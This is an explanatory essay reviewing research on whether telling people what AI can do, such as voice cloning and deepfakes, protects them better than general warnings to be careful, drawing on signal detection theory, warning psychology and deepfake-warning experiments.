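# Does telling people what AI can do protect them better than telling them to be careful?

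## The claim and how to measure protection

The public gets warnings about artificial intelligence from banks, police forces, schools, employers and the companies that build the systems. Many are general, such as "be careful online," "AI can make mistakes" or "check important information." Others are specific and describe what a system can now do, what its errors look like, how often it is wrong, or what to do when it might be wrong. Specific warnings seem likely to protect people better. For example, someone who knows that a program can copy a voice from a short recording should be better at handling a scam call than someone who has heard only that scams are getting more sophisticated. This is a hypothesis about how people judge and act, and experiments can test it.

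*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes one person for whom the answer mattered. In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, took a call from a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. She then heard what she took to be her daughter crying for help. The voice was a deepfake, which is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to appear authentic. She followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

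Less dramatic versions of the problem are far more common. People who ask a chatbot about the news have to decide whether to believe the answer. A 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers about news, as Stafford reports in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An engineer who reviews an AI agent's code, or a doctor who reads a scan alongside a machine's assessment, has to know when to overrule the machine. Both are at risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag.

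Distrusting everything would not solve these problems. A parent who disbelieves every report that their daughter has had an accident will sometimes ignore a real one, and an engineer who rejects all of an agent's code gains nothing from using the agent.

### What a specific message can contain

"Telling people what AI can do" can mean several different messages. The invented examples below are all written for the same cloned-voice scam, and the first is a general caution for comparison.

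| Kind of message | What it gives people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General caution | A call for care, or news that a risk exists, with nothing on how to recognise or handle it | "Phone scams are on the rise. Stay alert." |
| Capability statement | What an AI system can do | "A program can copy your daughter's voice from a short clip she posted online." |
| Detection cue | A concrete sign of a fake, a scam or an AI error | "A caller who wants gift cards, cryptocurrency or a wire transfer is probably a scammer." |
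| Technique explanation | How the deception works | "The caller plays a few seconds of crying, cuts it off and keeps you on the line, so that you are too frightened to check." |
| Reliability information | How often, or on which kinds of case, an AI system is wrong | "The app that screens your calls misses about one in six clones from one common type of voice generator." |
| Procedural advice | An action to take whatever one perceives | "Whoever it sounds like, hang up and ring your daughter on the number you already have." |

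The "one in six" comes from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which tested an automatic detector. The detector judged 94.5% of clips correctly overall, but got about one in six wrong (83.7% correct) when the clips came from generators that build speech piece by piece, as a chatbot builds text. For this scam, a figure about the listener may be more useful than one about the app. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), people who heard a real voice and then its clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time.

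Real advice usually combines several kinds of information. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, a page from the US consumer protection agency, includes a capability statement about voice cloning from a short clip, a description of how callers use fake lawyers and demands for secrecy, a list of suspicious payment methods, and the instruction to call back on a number known to be right. An FTC alert from March 2023 moves directly from the capability to the procedure: "Don’t trust the voice." Combining these makes sense as advice, but an experiment that gives people the whole page can show that the page works without showing which part was responsible.

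Some cues are also more useful than others, because a cue helps only to the extent that genuine calls lack it. A demand for gift cards is therefore much better evidence of a scam than a frightened voice. The FTC page lists urgency, secrecy and emotional pressure, and tells readers they can be sure such a call is a scam, but a daughter who really had broken her leg would also sound urgent and upset.

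### Better judgement or more suspicion

People can catch more fakes by getting better at telling fake from genuine, or by calling more things fake. Signal detection theory, which Stafford traces to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two.

Suppose that every call leaves the listener with some impression of how fake it sounds. Fakes leave a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap: some clones sound fine, and some real people on a bad line sound like robots. The listener sets a threshold and calls anything above it fake. A fake above the threshold is a hit, and a fake below it is a miss. A genuine call above it is a false alarm. Write H for the share of fakes that the listener calls fake and F for the share of genuine calls that the listener calls fake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the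 formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, because half the curve lies below its middle; 84% gives about 1, and 16% about −1. Discrimination, d′, is then the distance between the average impression that fakes leave and the average impression that genuine items leave. At 0 the listener cannot tell them apart. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c means reluctance to call things fake, and a negative c means readiness to do so. (Some publications drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

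Suppose an invented group of listeners calls 60% of fakes and 15% of genuine items fake. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.15) is −1.04, d′ is 1.29 and c is 0.39. They have some ability to tell the two apart and lean towards judging items genuine. After a general warning, they call 75% of fakes and 28% of genuine items fake. Their d′ is almost unchanged at 1.26, but c has fallen to −0.05, so they catch more fakes because they are readier to call any item fake. If they instead learned a useful cue, and called 75% of fakes but still only 15% of genuine items fake, d′ would rise to 1.71 because they had become better at telling the two apart.

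A test containing only fakes would not distinguish these two messages, because both raise hits from 60% to 75%. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. Percent correct can also mislead. In a test where half the items are fake, the general warning raises the listeners' score from 72.5% to 73.5%, even though their judgement has not improved. Researchers who study inoculation, the practice of warning people of a manipulation beforehand and showing them how it works, have been arguing over this distinction.

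Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voice clips were real or fake, and compared the results with those of a 2021 game of the same design. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech dropped from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that listeners have only become more sceptical, not worse at hearing the marks of synthesis. The criterion did fall, from 0.00 to −0.10, which fits greater scepticism, but d′ also fell, from 1.21 to 0.92. Players called more real speech fake without catching more fakes, so they were telling the two apart less well. Better generators probably explain part of the drop, since the newer game used 138 voice systems and the older one 13. The players were volunteers both times, so the comparison is loose.

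Both measures assume that the impressions from fakes and from genuine items follow bell curves of equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this assumption cannot be tested with fake-or-genuine answers alone. Where it fails, d′ shifts as people grow more suspicious, so small changes in d′ deserve some doubt.

### When fakes are rare

Half the items in a laboratory test may be fake, but the share in an inbox or on a phone line is usually much lower. When fakes are rarer, equally suspicious people wrongly doubt more genuine messages for each fake they catch. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 messages are fake and the invented listeners judge them at the same rates as before.

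| | H | F | d′ | c | Fakes caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 60% | 15% | 1.29 | 0.39 | 6 | 148.5 |
| After a general warning | 75% | 28% | 1.26 | −0.05 | 7.5 | 277.2 |
| After a useful cue | 75% | 15% | 1.71 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 148.5 |

With the warning, people catch 1.5 more fakes and raise 128.7 more false alarms, or about 86 extra false alarms for each additional fake caught. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, the same warning would have produced less than one extra false alarm per additional fake caught. With the cue, people also catch 1.5 more fakes, but raise no extra false alarms.

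The warning is worthwhile if one miss does more harm than 86 false alarms. Del Mastro's miss cost $5,400, so on her figures the break-even cost of a false alarm is about $63. If a false alarm means hanging up and spending two minutes calling a daughter at work, suspicion is well worth it. It would probably still be worth it if fakes were ten times rarer, which would lower the break-even cost to about $6.

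Suspicion does more harm when it leads people to refuse a request instead of checking it. A parent who ignores a real call from a hospital has no second chance to respond, whereas one who rings back learns within minutes whether the call was real. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* describes an experiment in which participants discarded 66% of phishing emails (messages that pose as a trusted sender to steal money or passwords) but also 22% of genuine ones. Participants who did better on the phishing emails tended to do worse on the genuine ones. A general warning that pushed everyone further in that direction would lead people to discard many legitimate emails, such as invoices.

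Rarity also changes how people judge, which the table doesn't account for. Studies of baggage screening have found that when targets are scarce (for example, in 2% of trials instead of 50%), searchers become less willing to report one, so hits and false alarms both fall, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to fix this. Only one, which used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Rarity has a similar effect on identity checks. In the experiments in *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever type of ID was rarer, matching or mismatched. According to the paper, under 1% of real travellers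 have a fake ID.

A hit rate from a balanced test probably overstates how often people catch fakes in ordinary life. This is also the strongest argument for general caution. If people who almost never see a fake drift towards trusting everything, a reminder that fakes exist may return their threshold for suspicion to a sensible level, even though it doesn't teach them to tell fakes from real content.

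### From test scores to protection

A message can improve d′ and still leave people unprotected, because someone can judge correctly and still act unsafely. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt, joined a video call, saw and heard people who seemed to be colleagues, and paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake. According to Arshad, the worker's suspicion was correct and came early enough, but the worker lacked a check that did not depend on faces and voices. The best outcome to measure is therefore whether people send the money, click the link or accept the machine's wrong answer, and whether they still act on genuine requests.

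The comparison matters as much as the outcome. To test the claim, a study has to compare a detection cue with general advice to be careful, because a cue that works better than no warning may still work no better than that advice.

A test given minutes after a lesson may also fail to show whether people are still protected when a scam call comes months later. In Müller and Choong's game, which showed the right answer after every clip, players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% once they had played more than fifteen. The gains levelled off at about twenty rounds. Scam calls give no such feedback, and an anonymous game that people play once or twice cannot show whether the four-point gain lasts a month.

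Transfer to new deceptions may be the hardest standard to meet. Synthetic speech was once easy to recognize by its robotic timbre and unnatural rhythm (*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, 2026), but unaided listening is now unreliable. Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice cloning scam that mimics loved ones* (2026) still lists unusual pauses in a loved one's voice as a red flag. Yet when Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played scam scripts in human and synthetic voices for *Can You Tell It's AI?*, listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion to identify the humans, and the synthetic clips had those too. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random. The exact figure means little with 22 participants and one voice product, but the study shows how a cue can stop working and then mislead people. Calling a known number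 avoids this problem because it does not depend on the quality of the clone.

Tests that use strangers' voices may also understate or overstate how well people detect a clone of someone they know. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used voices that its listeners did not know, and notes that a clone might convince a partner or close friend less easily. But Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, says that a voice resembling someone we know makes us drop our defences.

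## Theories of why specific warnings should work

Psychologists were studying what makes warnings work decades before voice cloning existed, and most of their theories grew out of research on smoking, household hazards and persuasive essays. The theories give different reasons for being specific, and they do not all support the same kind of specific message. Some suggest that telling people only what AI can do could backfire.

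### Threat and the ability to act

According to protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, people decide whether to protect themselves by judging how bad a threat is, how likely it is and whether the recommended response works. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out the response. A smoker, for example, can believe that quitting prevents cancer and still doubt that they can quit. Maddux and Rogers gave 153 student smokers essays that varied all four factors. Calling back on a known number should rate well on both effectiveness and self-efficacy, since it works however good the voice clone is and almost anyone can do it. Listening for signs of synthesis may rate poorly on both.

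Rogers originally multiplied the components together. Under that rule, a message that left people thinking nothing would help should produce no protection, however frightening it was. But in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals* (Rogers, 1985), 89 undergraduates read about a hypothetical danger, and their intentions fit addition much better than multiplication. If the components add, a capability statement should do some good by itself, and adding procedural advice should do more. The study is weak evidence for the additive rule because it measured only intentions about an imaginary danger.

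Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), people first judge the threat, and if it seems trivial or irrelevant they stop there. If it seems serious, they judge whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or dismissing the message as manipulation. Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear. Making a message scarier helps until the "critical point," where the threat starts to outweigh people's confidence that they can do something about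 it, and does harm after that.

Witte gives an example of each way of failing. In 1988 US health authorities urged 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. Testing was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they thought the danger was minor and their own homes safer than average. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened. Witte fitted the model to these cases afterwards, so they are illustrations rather than evidence that it works.

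Applied to AI, the model gives good reason to tell people specifically what to do, but much less reason to describe what AI can do. "A program can copy your daughter's voice from a short clip" makes the threat feel greater without telling people how to respond. Witte notes that people who get no information about a response fall back on experience and existing beliefs, and few people have much experience with cloned voices. Adding that even experts can't hear the difference would make matters worse. "Stay alert" would probably fail as the radon campaign did, because it never makes the threat feel relevant.

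An experiment could distinguish the two theories by giving one group a capability statement, one group procedural advice, one group both and one group neither. If the effects of the two components add, the capability statement should help about as much with the advice as without it. If Witte is right, a frightening capability statement should help people who also get the advice, but it should not help those who don't and may even harm them.

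### Practice against a weakened attack

Inoculation theory is based on an analogy with vaccines. The psychologist William McGuire, who developed it, thought that people rarely hear anyone challenge their most widely shared beliefs, and so have no practice in defending them. Exposure to a weakened attack on those beliefs should give people a defence and show them that they need one.

McGuire (1961) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*. The 168 students in the study were given health beliefs that almost all of them accepted, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Some read a message that raised two arguments against the belief and refuted them. Others read arguments in its favour. They then read a strong attack on the belief that used either the refuted arguments or new ones.

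Refuting arguments in advance protected students' beliefs almost completely against attacks that used those arguments, but not against attacks that used new ones. Agreement with the belief averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale without an attack, and 9.94 after an attack with no defence. When students read a refutation first, agreement averaged 12.16 after an attack that used the same arguments and 9.96 after one that used new arguments. Students who also read arguments supporting the belief resisted new attacks much better, averaging 11.25.

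This suggests that a lesson about one scam may not protect people from the next. But two earlier studies, which left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, had found that refutations did protect against new arguments. McGuire suggested that people need time to build their own defences once they realise their belief is vulnerable, and that their motivation to do so later fades. If so, protection against new attacks should rise for a while before it falls, and a test run straight after the lesson could miss it.

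Inoculation messages can contain a forewarning, which tells people that someone will try to change their mind, and a refutation, which shows them how to answer the attack. General caution about AI resembles a forewarning, while the closest equivalent of a refutation is an explanation of a deception technique with a harmless example. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) reports that when a message contains both, the forewarning produces most of the sense of threat. An early experiment found that the two together worked better than a forewarning alone. According to Compton, once people are concerned enough to start preparing, frightening them further doesn't seem to add much resistance. A general warning may therefore be useful as part of an inoculation but work poorly on its own.

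A deepfake is also not an argument, and resisting persuasion is different from judging well. McGuire measured how firmly students held on to truisms. One was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which is no longer standard advice, yet a defence that kept students believing it would have counted as a success. A test of inoculation against AI fakes therefore needs to include genuine items too.

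### Explicit wording and repeated notices

Research on product labels defines specificity more narrowly. *Effects of Explicitness in Conveying Severity Information in Product Warnings* (Laughery, Rowe-Hallbert and colleagues, 1991) defines an explicit warning as one that is specific about the injury that could follow, such as "can cause permanent blindness" instead of "may cause harm." An explicit warning should work better because the reader doesn't have to imagine the consequence.

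David Modic and Ross Anderson tested specific wording in browser warnings. On the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson says that people ignored a warning that a page "might harm your computer" but paid attention to one describing malware that would steal their bank details. Threatpost's *Using Psychology To Create A Better Malware Warning* describes a weaker effect, with people mostly heeding the warnings whatever the wording, but more so when it was concrete or appealed to authority. Browser warnings are also easier to act on than most AI warnings, because the browser has already identified the suspicious page. The user only has to take the warning seriously, whereas someone who reads an explicit account of voice cloning still has to work out which calls to doubt.

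Even a well-worded warning becomes less effective when it is repeated, because of habituation. The brain compares each new warning with its memory of earlier ones and gives it less attention if they match. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

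*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw about five permission warnings a day. Among people who saw the same design each time, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. Among those whose warnings varied in colour, symbols or movement, it fell only to 76%. Installing a risky app caused no harm, so participants may also have learned that nothing bad happened, but this was true for both groups and can't easily explain the gap between them.

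This experiment varied the look of the warning, so it is evidence that novelty helps, not that specific content does. People would presumably stop noticing a detailed list of deepfake signs too if they saw it every day. Habituation is a particular problem for a fixed line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every chatbot answer. The line appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so users lose almost nothing by learning to skip it.

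Reliability information could avoid part of this problem by appearing only where errors are likely. *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* makes the economic argument that informative warnings let people at high risk avoid something that people at low risk can reasonably accept. That benefit disappears if people can't process the information. A lawyer could probably use the warning "This assistant is often wrong about recent court cases," but not a table of benchmark scores.

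### The case for general vigilance

Detection cues can become outdated, as robotic-sounding speech already has, and people who keep using them may end up worse off than people who never learned them. Suppose that a robotic tone occurs in 60% of cloned calls and 5% of genuine ones. A listener who starts out thinking a call has a 50% chance of being fake should lower that estimate to about 30% if they hear no robotic tone. Now suppose that better software leaves the tone in only 10% of cloned calls. Its absence should then lower the estimate only to about 49%, but someone relying on the old lesson would still lower it to 30%, and so be too confident that the call is genuine even if they don't overrate their own skill.

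The argument is weaker against cues about what a scammer wants. Engineers are trying to remove flaws such as a robotic voice, but a thief still has to ask for money at some point. Scammers may stop asking for gift cards, but better voice software won't make that request less suspicious.

General caution also covers threats that nobody has described yet, and there is evidence that vague warnings can change how people respond. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments that warned people before they received a persuasive message. Across 17 results, the warnings reduced persuasion by 0.38 standard deviations. Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade reduced it about as much (0.45) as those that gave the topic and position (0.42).

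But these forewarnings were more specific than "be careful online." Each came no more than 15 minutes before one particular message, so people knew what to resist. The effect disappeared in the three experiments that distracted participants with filler tasks between the warning and the message. It was also close to zero for topics that mattered little to participants. And the experiments measured how much people resisted, but not whether they resisted bad arguments more than good ones, so general suspicion could explain the result.

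A short notice may work mainly by reminding people of what they already know. Smith's *On-product Warnings as Reminders* explores this possibility for product labels. If notices work this way, "watch out for scams" could help someone who has learned to call back but do nothing for someone who hasn't. General warnings would then depend on earlier specific teaching rather than replace it.

Mindfulness training is a more promising alternative to lists of cues. Atlanta Fed (2021) describes an experiment with students who already knew the rules for spotting phishing. Half got more training on the rules, and half learned to stop and consider what an email was asking them to do before acting. The mindfulness group fell for fewer mock attacks. In *Learning Not to Take the Bait*, a study that trained 453 undergraduates, mindfulness training also helped people tell phishing from genuine email better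 than rules training did, and it made them more cautious. These results count against relying on lists of tricks, but they don't show that "be careful" works, because stopping to consider a request is a fairly specific procedure.

### Compliance under pressure

All of these theories assume that people have a chance to use what they know. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) argues that AI-enabled fraud works by taking that chance away. The caller claims authority, sets a deadline and demands secrecy, and may keep the victim on a live call so that breaking off to check seems rude or impossible. Ashraf calls this "decision compression." On this view, defences should aim to protect the decision rather than improve detection. People should wait at least five minutes, verify the request through a contact stored beforehand, and have a second person approve any large payment.

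The argument fits the Hong Kong worker who suspected phishing and paid anyway, and Wood and Quinn's finding that distraction removed the benefit of a warning. But Ashraf has no experiment to support it and has applied the model systematically only to the Hong Kong case. Ashraf also writes, from consulting experience, that victims knew fraud was possible but didn't recognize that the conversation they were having was fraudulent. That is still a failure of recognition, though they failed to recognize the scam rather than the fake voice. A cue such as "a boss who forbids you to tell anyone is probably not your boss" might therefore help at the moment Ashraf is worried about.

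Procedural advice can also become outdated. Ashraf expects criminals to respond to callback rules by intercepting the calls and answering in a cloned voice. That would be much harder than cloning the voice, so procedural advice should last longer than advice about how fakes sound.

The theories make different bets, and for each there is a result that should lower confidence in it.

| Theory | Message it supports | Result that would count against it |
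|---|---|---|
| Protection motivation | Capability statement plus procedural advice, each adding something | An easy, effective procedure adds nothing to the capability statement |
| Extended parallel process | Capability statement only when procedural advice comes with it | A frightening capability statement alone protects as well as the pair |
| Inoculation | Forewarning plus a technique explanation with a weakened example | A forewarning alone protects just as well |
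| Explicit wording | Capability statement that names the harm | People heed vague warnings just as often |
| Habituation | Notices that change or appear rarely, whatever their content | People heed an unchanged daily notice as much after weeks as at the start |
| General vigilance | General caution shortly before the risk | People catch more new kinds of fake only by doubting more genuine items |
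| Compliance under pressure | Procedural advice | Under pressure, people taught only cues refuse fraudulent requests just as often |

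## Experiments that warn people about deepfakes

Public messages about deepfakes usually tell viewers that convincing fake videos exist, or that a particular video is fake. They rarely recommend an action or teach viewers to recognise a fake, so on Witte's account they should work poorly. Researchers have tested both kinds of message by showing people real and fake videos with and without a warning.

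### Telling viewers that fakes exist

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in the UK five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Everyone first watched a minute of a genuine interview to learn how Cruise looks and talks. One group then saw five genuine clips, and a second saw four of those clips plus a deepfake. Neither group received a warning. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes. The clip that people in both groups picked out most often was genuine.

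A third group saw the same videos as the second, but first read a short explanation of deepfakes and learned that at least one of the five clips was fake. In this group, 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else. That is better than it may look, because it required judging all five clips correctly, and someone who is right about each clip 65% of the time would do so only 11.6% of the time. Among those who picked a single clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. But 45% picked more than one clip, and so wrongly flagged at least one genuine video.

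Lewis and colleagues take this as a hint that warnings make people doubt genuine videos too. Their design can't confirm this, because the unwarned groups were asked a different question, about whether anything seemed odd, and no group was warned before seeing five genuine clips. The phrase "at least one" in the warning may also have led people to look for a second fake.

About 36% of participants had heard of deepfakes before. Among the unwarned viewers, these people were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, after adjusting for age and other differences. Their rate rose by only 6.6 points when a deepfake was present, which could be due to chance. So people who knew about deepfakes were more suspicious but not clearly better at noticing one. However, the experiment didn't assign who knew about deepfakes, so these people may have been more suspicious to begin with.

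In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) randomly assigned who saw a warning about deepfakes. In their first experiment, in 2020, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a notice above the video, headed "WARNING." It said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, and that a computer could now convincingly manipulate videos of people "to make them appear to say things they’ve never said."

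Viewers then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The notice raised the average rating of the deepfake by 0.5 points, from −0.4 to 0.1, and that of the real video by 0.73 points. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, but a notice that helped people spot fakes would have raised the deepfake's rating more.

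The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position in his party. Among 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican, the notice raised the deepfake rating by 0.26 points. It also reduced the share who said it was true that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

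With the notice, the share of viewers who agreed that they had seen a deepfake rose from 24.2% to 35.4% for the fake politician video, and from 24.2% to 34.6% for the real Romney clip. If these are treated as hits and false alarms, d′ (the ability to tell fake from real) rose from 0 to about 0.02, while c (reluctance to call a video a deepfake) fell from 0.70 to 0.39. On that basis, the notice almost entirely increased suspicion rather than accuracy, though the comparison is crude because the rates come from different videos and different people.

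The test was hard because the deepfake put the actor's face onto the actor's own performance. The voice, words and gestures were all genuine, so viewers could detect the fake only from how the face was rendered. A message can't do much to help viewers tell fake from real when they have almost no cues to use. This problem doesn't affect the results for the real videos, which are more worrying.

The notice is mostly a capability statement, because it describes what a computer can now do to a video, though the heading and the mention of concerned scientists add some general caution. The result therefore counts against the idea that knowing what AI can do is enough for people to tell real from fake. It doesn't show that a capability statement does worse than "be careful," because no group saw a purely general warning. Ternovski and colleagues describe their notice as alarmist and warn against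 assuming that every way of informing people about deepfakes would have the same effect. The notice's position may also matter, because people who see a deepfake warning directly above a video could reasonably conclude that someone put it there for a reason.

### Telling viewers that this video is fake

A warning that a specific video is a deepfake gives viewers much more information than a general warning, because they don't have to detect the fake themselves. If they believe the warning, they should ignore what the video appears to prove. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether they do.

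Their first two experiments used a one-minute video in which a hidden camera in a bar seems to catch "John Carter," a fictional local official, admitting that he took a bribe. There were three versions: a real recording with an actor, a deepfake with another actor's face, and a control version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. The control showed how guilty people thought Carter was when they had seen him but hadn't heard a confession.

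The generic warning asked viewers to be aware that deepfake videos exist. The specific warning said that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video." Both then explained that deepfakes can show people saying things they never said, and that machine learning was making realistic ones easier to produce. The generic warning therefore combined general caution with a statement of what AI can do, much like Ternovski's notice. Comparing the two warnings shows the added effect of flagging the actual video.

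In the first experiment, 175 Americans saw either the control video or the deepfake with the specific warning. The second, with 275 Americans, combined the real video and the deepfake with each kind of warning. Viewers rated whether the video was a deepfake and whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say." The second experiment gave these averages:

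| Video | Warning | Is it a deepfake? | Is he guilty? | Judged him guilty and cited the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 0.27 | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.18 | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 1.88 | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 0.33 | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real | Generic | −0.18 | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real | Specific | 0.97 | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Control | None | 0.00 | −0.29 | 10.4% |

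Without a warning, people rated the real video and the deepfake almost identically on both questions. The specific warning convinced many people that the deepfake was fake. The generic warning lowered ratings of guilt nearly as much as the specific one, but it did not convince many people that the video was fake. Those who received it seem to have given less weight to video evidence in general.

This conflicts somewhat with Ternovski's results, where a similar message made people call videos fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so an effect as large as Ternovski's remains possible for the deepfake, but not for the real video, because its rating moved slightly the other way. The results may differ because Clark and Lewandowsky's unwarned viewers were already unsure about the video, whereas Ternovski's leaned towards thinking theirs was real. Grainy-looking secret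 footage from a bar might raise doubts by itself.

Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because they could feed cynicism about all video. In their results table, however, the generic warning cut the guilt rating by 1.41 points for the deepfake and by 0.69 for the real video, opening a gap between two ratings that had been almost equal. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few participants it could easily be due to chance. Still, it makes the experiment weak evidence that the warning produced only indiscriminate doubt.

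The main finding is that the deepfake still influenced viewers who had received a specific warning. In the second experiment, the unlabelled deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, or 37% as much. In the first experiment, warned viewers of the deepfake averaged 0.87 on guilt, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and they also considered Carter less suitable for public office.

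Some of these viewers may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 viewers said this. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and 53.8% of them judged Carter guilty and cited what the video showed, compared with 12% of the control group. In the second experiment, 47 viewers who had received either warning said the deepfake was fake, and 44.7% of them still judged Carter guilty and cited what it showed.

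The third experiment replaced the corrupt official with "Amelia Palmer," a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating a burger. It ran in the UK with 223 people and used only the specific warning. Warned viewers of the deepfake averaged 1.04 on whether she had eaten the burger, compared with 2.00 for unwarned viewers of the real video. Of the 30 who accepted that they had seen a deepfake, half still relied on it to find her guilty. The experiment had no control video, so it can't show how many people would have believed the story without hearing her confess.

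There are at least two reasons to doubt that people were relying on evidence they knew to be worthless. First, the analysis groups "maybe," "probably" and "definitely" together, and someone who thinks the video may be fake can consistently think that the man in it may be guilty. Second, neither Carter nor Palmer exists. Viewers had to judge a fictional person from a fictional deepfake, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility but say that nothing in viewers' written explanations points to it. They also note that people readily judge film characters guilty although they know the film is fiction. That comparison supports the objection more than it answers it, because a viewer who judges a film villain guilty is following the plot, which is different from believing that a crime took place.

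In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more people, 1,250 in each of two experiments. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above the ratings from people who had only read about the accident. Even when a voiceover added that the witness had fraud convictions, the video still had about half the effect it had with a respectable witness and no warning. One explanation is that people want to know who was driving, and only the deepfake names anyone. Another is that the warning called the content "likely to be false," so it may be reasonable to give it some belief.

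*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The experiments avoided the problem of fictional people by using real politicians. Deepfakes showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Viewers found the videos much less believable than genuine speeches, but still rated both politicians lower afterwards. Fact-checks reduced belief further but didn't repair the reputations, and a media literacy warning with tips on questioning sources had almost no effect. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, which the single-session experiments couldn't have detected.

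### What older deepfakes can show

Ternovski's face swap dates from 2020. The Pelosi and Buma videos date from 2021, used voice actors and had small visual glitches. The Tom Cruise clip was public by 2022. Clark and Lewandowsky showed their face swap in 2022 and 2023, and in 2024 used a fully generated video from a model trained on three minutes of footage. Spearing also used a commercial video generator to create the witness.

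Detection scores from the older videos are a poor guide to how well people would do now. If viewers missed a 2020 face swap, a bare warning is unlikely to help them spot a newer fake with fewer flaws. Warnings' effects on how people judge real videos depend much less on the technology, because real videos such as the Romney clip haven't changed. But the audience has changed. Only about a third of Lewis's participants had heard of deepfakes, and a notice should have less effect on people who already know the information in it. They may also start out more suspicious, as the players in Müller and Choong's voice game did.

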